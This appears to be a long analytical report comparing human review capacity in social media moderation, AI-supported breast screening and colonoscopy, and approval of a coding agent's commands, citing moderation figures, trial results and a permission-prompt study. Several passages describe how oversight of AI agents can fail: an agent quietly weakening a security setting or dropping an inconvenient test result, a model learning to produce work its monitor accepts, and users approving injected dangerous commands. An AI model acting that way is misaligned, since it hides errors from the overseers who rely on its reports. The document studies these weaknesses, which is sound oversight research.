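People can appeal when Meta removes their posts or rejects their reports. If Meta stands by its decision, they may be able to take the case to its Oversight Board or an independent dispute body. Meta also audits random samples of decisions made by software and by moderators. Before it switches on a new classifier, it logs what the classifier would have done and has people check the results. All of this checking draws on the same budget of human attention as the review queue.

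### Volumes, languages and error rates

In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary, unpaid content from Facebook in the EU. Software made 81 percent of these removals. The share varied widely between rules:

| Rule broken | Removed | Removed by software | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
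| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Without spam, the automated share falls to 66 percent. People still do most of the moderation when a post's meaning depends on who is talking to whom, as in bullying and threats.

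Meta restored posts much more often after complaints about nudity than after complaints about bullying. This could mean that moderators make fewer mistakes than software, or that mistakes about bullying are harder to recognize on review. A second look usually settles whether a picture shows a naked person or a statue, but two moderators can read the same insult and both be unsure, so the second may let the first decision stand. The shares of posts restored are approximate because some restored posts belong to complaints from an earlier period.

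Meta had 635 moderators for German across Facebook and Instagram, 343 for Italian, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. With a single Maltese moderator, nobody else can give a second opinion in Maltese or cover the night. Slovakia has one Slovak-language moderator for every 48,000 Facebook users, and Latvia has one Latvian-language moderator for about every 370,000. About 4,600 other moderators worldwide handle material, such as nudity, that usually doesn't require knowledge of a particular language. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024).

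As an indicator of its software's accuracy, Meta reports the share of posts the software acts on that are later restored. On Facebook, the rate was 23.1 percent in Italian, 18.5 in German, 10.7 in English and 6.4 in Estonian. It would be surprising if the software's error rate in Estonian were only a third of its rate in German. Meta can only restore posts whose removal somebody questions, and it acknowledges that it does not restore every post removed by mistake. A low rate may therefore mean that the software is accurate or that the appeals process finds few of its mistakes.

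The overturn rate also leaves out everything the software missed. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report their DSA figures in a common format that includes the catch rate (called "recall"). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first such reports from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent and a catch rate of 52 percent.

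When violations are rare, a classifier can be highly accurate overall and still miss nearly half of them. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A classifier that catches 520 of them, misses 480, and wrongly flags 22 other posts makes 502 mistakes, so it is right about 99.95 percent of the time.

TikTok reported a much higher catch rate, 94 percent, but probably measured something else. It also reported an accuracy of 91.8 percent and a precision, the share of flagged posts that really were bad, of 97.6 percent. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, about 96 percent of that set must have broken the rules. The set looks like posts that were already under suspicion, since a random sample of TikTok uploads couldn't contain so many violations. The catch rate would then leave out bad posts that nobody suspected. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set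 of posts, perhaps because they are averages over countries. YouTube reported a catch rate of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements, which is hard to take literally.

Trujillo and colleagues found other contradictions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but did not mark a single decision as fully automated in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. The eight platforms sent the database 630 million decisions in six months. Checking each one for a minute would take about 14,000 people doing six hours of careful review a day.

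Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for 189 million users. The remaining 6 million or so removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators look at far more than 13 posts a day, since they also handle appeals and posts that turn out to be acceptable, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how much attention the work took.

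### Choosing what to look at first

When moderators can't get through the queue, its order determines which posts they don't check in time. Meta ranks posts by severity, virality (how fast they are spreading) and the likelihood of a violation. Multiplying the three is one simple way to combine them, and gives the expected harm from a post before someone next looks at it.

Suppose a moderator has time for two of the five posts below. The harm scores are invented.

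| Post | Arrived | Chance of a violation | Harm per 1,000 views | Expected views | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a small group | 9:00 | 90% | 1 | 200 | 0.18 |
| Fake prize draw | 9:05 | 60% | 2 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Clip that may call for an attack | 9:10 | 20% | 20 | 50,000 | 200 |
| Nude photo | 9:15 | 95% | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Post encouraging self-harm | 9:20 | 50% | 100 | 300 | 15 |

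A moderator who reviews posts in order of arrival will see the insult and the prize draw, which have a combined expected harm of about 6, while one who ranks posts by expected harm will see the clip and the self-harm post, which have a combined 215. The moderator who uses the ranking will remove fewer posts on average (0.7 compared with 1.5), because the clip is probably acceptable. Judging moderators by how many posts they remove would therefore reward the worse method.

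The ranking has its own problems. If more urgent posts keep arriving, nobody ever reads the insult, and the person it targets gets no answer. Somebody also has to decide that encouraging self-harm is 50 times as bad per view as a nude photo. A classifier estimates the chance of a violation, so posts with a new kind of violation it doesn't recognise will sink to the bottom. Moderators will find those posts only through user reports or an audit sample that ignores the ranking.

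### Spring 2020

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their moderators home. Many could not do their usual work there, partly because the material was private and sensitive. Both companies turned to software, but they used their remaining moderators differently.

YouTube let its software remove more videos without a human check and warned creators to expect more mistakes. It said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. To limit the damage, it mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that can close a channel, when nobody had reviewed the video. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

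Facebook reserved its remaining reviewers for the most harmful material, such as posts about suicide and child exploitation, and relied more on software elsewhere. It could not always offer appeals. The companies' own enforcement reports show what followed:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
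| YouTube: videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |

On YouTube, removals of suspected violent extremism and of videos that might harm children more than tripled. Creators appealed about 3 percent of all removals, much as before, but they won half of those appeals, up from a quarter. The number of wrongful removals is uncertain, but it was at least the 161,000 that YouTube reversed. If removals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the total was about 5.7 million, though creators with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

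By September, YouTube had brought back more human review. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the software had removed too many acceptable videos because it could not make judgments as nuanced as a person's. He also defended the software's speed, noting that more than half of the removed videos came down before anyone had watched them.

Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled, which the company attributed largely to better detection in several languages. But removals of suicide and self-injury content fell by almost half on Facebook and by nearly four fifths on Instagram, even though the company had told its remaining reviewers to prioritize such content. Facebook said it relies heavily on people to moderate this material, including to find the originals that its matching tools need to remove copies. When a reviewer stops work, the company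 can therefore lose many more removals than the reviewer would have made by hand.

A fall in removals can mean that a platform has fewer violations or that it is catching a smaller share of them. Suppose a platform removes 500,000 posts in one quarter and 400,000 in the next. If it caught half of all violations in both quarters, violations fell from a million to 800,000. If there were a million violations in both quarters, the catch rate fell from 50 to 40 percent. In 2020 there was good reason to suspect a lower catch rate. Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers, and removals of self-injury content on Instagram climbed back to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, as some reviewers returned.

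Appeals couldn't show how accurate Facebook's removals were, because the company had cut back on appeals too. The numbers of complaints and restored posts both fell, which might have looked like an improvement to someone who didn't know the reason.

A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of views, which takes many labels when violations are rare. If 0.07 percent of views are of violating content, a simple random sample needs about 550,000 views to estimate that share to within a tenth of its value. At 30 seconds per view, the labeling takes about 4,600 hours for one rule on one platform. Meta can reduce this by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, but people still have to label the sample, and a platform short of moderators will be tempted to move them to other work.

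### Seconds per post

Platforms publish more about the number of moderators than about their working day. The best descriptions of that day come from journalists and lawsuits, and many are several years old. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton of The Verge interviewed moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. A typical moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, or 300 a day. Moderators had half an hour for lunch, two 15-minute breaks and nine minutes of "wellness time". If a shift lasted eight hours, they had 411 minutes for decisions, or about 82 seconds for each.

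A TikTok moderator described having even less time in a 2021 lawsuit, alleging that she could spend no more than 25 seconds on a video and had to watch three to ten at once. These are one side's claims, but a platform reviewing so many videos can hardly avoid some time limit.

Each week, the Phoenix contractor's auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of a moderator's 1,500 decisions. Facebook wanted moderators to match the audited answer 95 percent of the time, and the site was at about 92 percent. A weekly sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for one moderator, which is too wide to show whether that person meets the target. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

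More time per post would not remove all of these mistakes. Moderators have to apply detailed rules that change often, and the auditor's answer is another person's reading of the same rules.

The material moderators see also limits how long they can do the work. In Elton (2026), *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar says it includes pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators, who would each get at least $1,000, and more with a diagnosis. YouTube agreed to a $4.3 million settlement in 2022. In Kenya, a psychiatrist examined 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and its contractor, and diagnosed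 all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

People who join a lawsuit are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, so the Kenyan figure is not the rate for all moderators. A 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues had less extreme results. About a quarter of the moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress. A survey at a single point in time can't prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that.

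Platforms can offer reviewers counselling, breaks and rotation to milder material, all of which reduce the usable minutes in a day. Turnover reduces them further. Meta gives people who review allegedly illegal content several weeks of training. If training takes four weeks and a moderator quits after a year, the company spends about 8 percent of that person's paid time on training and then loses their experience. A capacity formula that counts every minute of review equally would leave this out, because an hour of child abuse material strains a reviewer more than an hour of spam.

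The best argument for automating moderation is that it spares reviewers from watching material such as beheading videos. Software does not need to be better than people at this work to be worth using.

### Replacing the moderators

Meta's first step, announced in January 2025, was to limit its proactive searches to illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post. It also required more evidence before removing a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes.

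The harm that followed was small by Meta's own measure. TechRound reports that bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of viewed content on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and that violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent and graphic material to filter changes meant to reduce wrongful removals. Meta therefore appears to have accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer false alarms. The change also shifted some of the detection work to users, who are not paid for it and may never see what happens in a closed group whose members all approve.

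In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors over the next few years. People would still train and evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The company said that in early tests the AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

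Large language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. For some types of content, Meta planned to reach 90 percent by the end of 2026. The company says the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people on average and find 10 percent more violations.

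An average like this can hide large differences between types of content. If people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the models make 87, but they could make far fewer than people on scams and more on sarcasm in Latvian. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Meta rejects the criticism and points to its test results.

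TikTok has also cut its moderators for the EU, reporting 6,354 in the first half of 2024, 5,807 at the end of that year and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41 percent in two years. Elton reports that in August 2025 it announced hundreds of layoffs among its London moderators. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes cuts at both companies that affect hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, as the platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere. Ouazar objects that moderators protect the public from whatever the software misses, which the automated share of removals can't measure. That share would rise to 100 percent if TikTok dismissed all its moderators, however much the software missed.

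So far there is little independent evidence on whether the replacement has increased errors. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in 11 or 12 is wrong. That is slightly better than the one or two in ten of January 2025. But Meta had stopped searching for many of the less severe violations, where mistakes are probably more common, so the new AI may have contributed little to the improvement. Over the first half of 2026, the share of Facebook views going to nudity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to language models. The share going to violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

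TikTok's figures are also hard to interpret. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the company removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them automatically, and that 97.6 percent of the automated decisions were accurate. The other 2.4 percent amount to about 2.5 million wrongful removals. Removals fell to 104 million in the next half-year although the audience grew, and the fall has more than one possible explanation.

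The DSA does not prescribe what resources a platform must devote to moderation, according to the *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), which addressed the changes at TikTok. It does require platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and to let users challenge decisions. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and contesting decisions fall short of the law.

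These tools matter more as moderators become scarcer, because platforms can use complaints to decide where to direct their remaining attention. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in the EU in about two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Some cases go on to independent dispute bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions they ruled on. This 60 percent reversal rate doesn't show how often Facebook is wrong overall, because people take only the cases they feel strongly about to an outside body. Meta carried out the outside decision in only 32 percent of disputes.

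### How overseeing an AI agent differs

A moderator can usually judge a post by reading the comment or watching the start of the video, which takes well under two minutes. An AI agent's commands can be harder to judge, because a harmful one may look harmless to a reviewer who hasn't read the 50 commands before it or doesn't understand the system it runs on. Cutting the time per post from 80 seconds to 40 makes moderators somewhat less accurate, but a reviewer with 40 seconds for a long change to unfamiliar code may not be able to judge it at all.

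Violations are also common enough for moderators to practise on. They are a tiny share of all views, but ranking concentrates them in the queue, and moderators removed more than 4 million pieces of content from Facebook in the EU in six months. Moderators therefore stay familiar with most kinds of violation, so the prevalence effect should affect them less. These examples also train the classifiers and let Meta compare their error rates with people's. By contrast, a capable agent may do something seriously wrong so rarely that its overseers have almost no real examples to learn from and cannot reliably tell whether a new monitor is 13 percent better than the old one.

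Finally, a person whose post disappears usually notices and can complain without any effort by the platform. In half a year, Facebook users filed 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and 1.9 million about posts that Meta had left up. The complaints about removals led moderators to 786,000 posts that Meta then restored. An audit could have found those posts only by checking millions of correct removals too. When an AI agent weakens a security setting or drops an inconvenient test result without saying so, nobody may know enough to object. The overseer would then have to find the mistake without a complaint, and might not learn of it until something breaks.

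## Breast screening: using AI to ration radiologists' reading time

When a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the mistake is usually discovered later, because the tumour grows, somebody notices it, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore count the misses that nobody noticed at the time, which is rarely possible in other kinds of review.

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that, in Danish data from 2014 to 2018, first readers alone caught 63.7 percent of cancers and double reading caught 73.9 percent, with about the same false alarm rate.

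But most second readings find no extra cancer. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report that Norwegian screening found cancer in 0.63 percent of women in 2024. Combined with the Danish catch rates, this suggests a second reader finds one extra cancer in roughly 1,150 mammograms. Breast radiologists are scarce, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes them reading hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. It would help to know in advance which mammograms need a second reader.

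### Letting a risk score assign the second reader

The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested this idea. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

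In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. The system also flagged roughly the top 1 percent as extra high risk, and readers were instructed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

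Readers could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots on the image. It hid these marks at first, and readers were supposed to turn them on only after they had examined the image themselves. Readers saw no AI information for the control group. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which one.

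Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score early to create what they call a beneficial bias. Readers should miss fewer cancers when they know cancer is likely, and raise fewer false alarms when they know it is unlikely. The score separated the examinations sharply. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which tested the same version of Transpara on archived Norwegian mammograms, 87 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that share also held in Sweden, screening found cancer in about one in 13 women with a score of 10 and one in 1,100 of the others. The prevalence effect should therefore be weaker among the high-scoring examinations but stronger among the low-scoring ones, which only one person reads.

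### The count for 1,000 women

Hernström and colleagues report 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 readings for 52,872 women in the control group. Counting each consensus meeting as two readings gives almost exactly these totals. The interval cancers in the last row come from the trial's final results. Doctors diagnosed these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one or within two years.

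| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second readings | 1,000 | 79 |
| Readings in consensus meetings | 74 | 76 |
| All readings, from the reported totals | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Women recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |

About seven of the 79 second readings were for women whose examinations the AI failed to score. The total number of readings fell by 44 percent.

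The saving in hours is less dramatic because experienced radiologists read mammograms quickly. Hovda and colleagues measured a median reading time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41, excluding readings longer than ten minutes. At 41 seconds each, 920 fewer readings save about ten and a half hours per 1,000 women. Norwegian centres allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, so the 1.5 extra recalls in the AI group would use up an hour and a half of the saving.

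Reading screening mammograms takes only 9 percent of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Hovda and colleagues calculate that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every woman would free 4.5 percent of their time. If the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved. In the MASAI trial, the false alarm rate barely changed, so this problem did not arise.

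### Cancers found and cancers missed

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 29 percent more per woman screened. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that readers missed fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the AI narrowly passed. The difference, 82 cases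 against 93, could easily be due to chance, although the Lancet's press release, reproduced by McDonald in *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, treats it as an established reduction.

Counting interval cancers as misses, screening caught 80.5 percent of known cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without. The difference was statistically significant, but both rates depend on an incomplete count of the cancers present. Screening and follow-up together found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, though random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the gap may be chance, but much of the rest probably reflects cancers that AI-supported readers found early, while similar cancers in the control group had not yet been found.

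Some of those hidden cancers will turn up at later screenings, when treatment may be harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them (overdiagnosis) leads only to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group, which is reassuring. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

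### Radiologists who got the wrong answer from the AI

MASAI's AI was usually helpful, so we can learn little from the trial's totals about how readers behave when the AI is wrong. To test this, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

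| Experience | Correct rating when the AI was right | Correct rating when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The study does not report how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms without advice, so the drop may partly reflect harder images. A wrong category is also not always a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. The ratings did not affect real patients, and a system that is wrong on 30 percent of cases would be far worse than those in clinical use. A more reliable system would mislead readers less often, though they might also trust it more.

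In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With AI, they also spent less time looking at the area containing the cancer. The AI's false alarms did less harm, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers generally dismissed them.

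The 39 percent is a rough figure, because the study had only ten readers and its 60 examinations contained unusually many AI errors. But it concerns the most worrying case for a scheme like MASAI. If the AI overlooks a cancer and gives the examination a low score, one person reads it instead of two, and the low score may make that reader less careful.

### Colonoscopists after the AI is switched off

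People may also get worse at working without the AI, like the first section's hypothetical lawyer who loses skill by reviewing AI drafts. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. These doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

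In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The decline remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

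The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies.

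A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients before the AI period and 30.0 percent after it. This trial also lacked a separate comparison group, and it would have missed a decline limited to smaller growths. Even so, it makes the Polish result look less like a general rule. An organisation that relies on AI-assisted reviewers would be wise to test them without AI occasionally, but it shouldn't assume that they will lose a fifth of their skill within a few months.

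### Why a system can improve while its readers defer

The results of MASAI and the reader experiments are compatible because MASAI counted all cancers, including the many that the AI helped readers find, while Dratsch and Taib focused on the cases where the AI was wrong.

Suppose 100 women have cancer, and double reading without AI would catch 74 of the cancers, as in MASAI's control group. With AI, suppose 80 of the cancers are flagged and readers catch 90 percent of those, or 72. Readers catch only 39 percent of the 20 that the AI misses, or about eight. The total rises to 80, even though readers do much worse on the AI's misses than they would have done without it. If the AI flagged only 60 of the cancers, the same readers would catch about 70 in total, fewer than they would without AI. The 60, 80 and 90 percent figures are invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on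 the share of cancers the AI flags.

Whether the reader sees the AI's risk score also matters. If the score only decides who reads a mammogram and the reader never sees it, it doesn't affect the reader's judgment. A woman whose score is wrongly low then gets one independent reading instead of two, which on the Danish figures lowers the catch rate from about 74 percent to about 64. Showing the reader a wrong answer can also make that one reading less accurate. The platforms in the previous section similarly ranked posts by risk but left moderators to decide whether a post broke a rule.

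MASAI combined both uses, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hiding the marks until the end gave readers a chance to form their own view of the image, though they already knew the score. They did not accept every alarm, since they recalled only 39 percent of women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence of whether they resisted reassuring scores, the kind that misled Taib's readers.

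The published results are totals for each group, so they don't show how the AI affected individual radiologists. Because the same people read for both groups, any loss of unaided skill would have lowered the control group's results and made the AI look better. The control group's detection rate shows no obvious sign of this, at 5.1 per 1,000 among roughly the first 80,000 women and 5.0 in the full trial. But MASAI's radiologists still read without AI in about half their sessions, and radiologists at a hospital that used the system for every woman would lose that practice.

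### Conditions that AI oversight rarely has

An organisation that oversees AI agents could copy much of MASAI's design by randomly assigning some actions to ordinary review and others to review guided by a risk score. It could easily find 100,000 actions to include, but it would have more difficulty identifying which approvals were mistakes. MASAI used biopsies, two years of follow-up and a cancer registry that recorded diagnoses whether or not the screening had found anything, while an agent's mistakes may stay hidden until they cause a failure.

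Breast cancer also looks much the same from one year to the next, and tumours don't change in response to detection software, so researchers can test a new version on old mammograms whose outcomes they know. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of Transpara gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. Researchers could see this lack of improvement only because follow-up had identified the missed cancers.

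Old records are a weaker guide to how an AI agent will behave, because a new model may make different mistakes or learn to produce work that its monitor accepts. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman screened to the final result. A developer might replace both the agent and its monitor several times during a study that long.

Serious failures may also be too rare for a trial of this size. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20 percent increase in an outcome that affected 1.76 women per 1,000. If an agent's overseers miss a serious failure once in 100,000 actions, a trial with the same precision would need about 18 million actions. At 10,000 actions a day, that would take almost five years, and somebody would still have to find out how each action turned out.

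## Approving a coding agent's commands one by one

A permission prompt pauses a coding agent before an action so the user can allow or refuse it. By default, Claude Code, the agent from the Greenfields trial, asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

One request can lead to many prompts. An agent asked to fix a failing test may edit a file, run the test, find a new error and try again. Twenty such rounds produce 40 prompts, and a developer may hand over several such tasks a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. At two minutes each, 100 prompts would take 200 of a developer's 360 usable minutes.

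Approval prompts often give users little to base a decision on. Most of those in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so a user who hasn't opened the script can't tell what it will do. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, which may include some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

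### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of prompts according to Anthropic's March article and 97 percent according to its August article. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts if 1 percent were dangerous.

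The share of prompts a person refuses depends on the base rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

share refused = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people approve harmless ones. If 1 percent of commands are dangerous, someone who catches all of them and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the harmless ones refuses about 3 percent overall. So does someone who catches only 14 percent of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 2.9 percent of the harmless ones.

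Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do push back on the agent. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, and a routine command gives them less to object to. The gap between 39 and 3 percent therefore isn't a clean measure of attention either.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which means the users had chosen not to review commands at all.

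Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many ration their attention, and 77 percent said they check more closely when a request would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges. This policy is sensible if people notice those requests.

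### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

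The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an agent's action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
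|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

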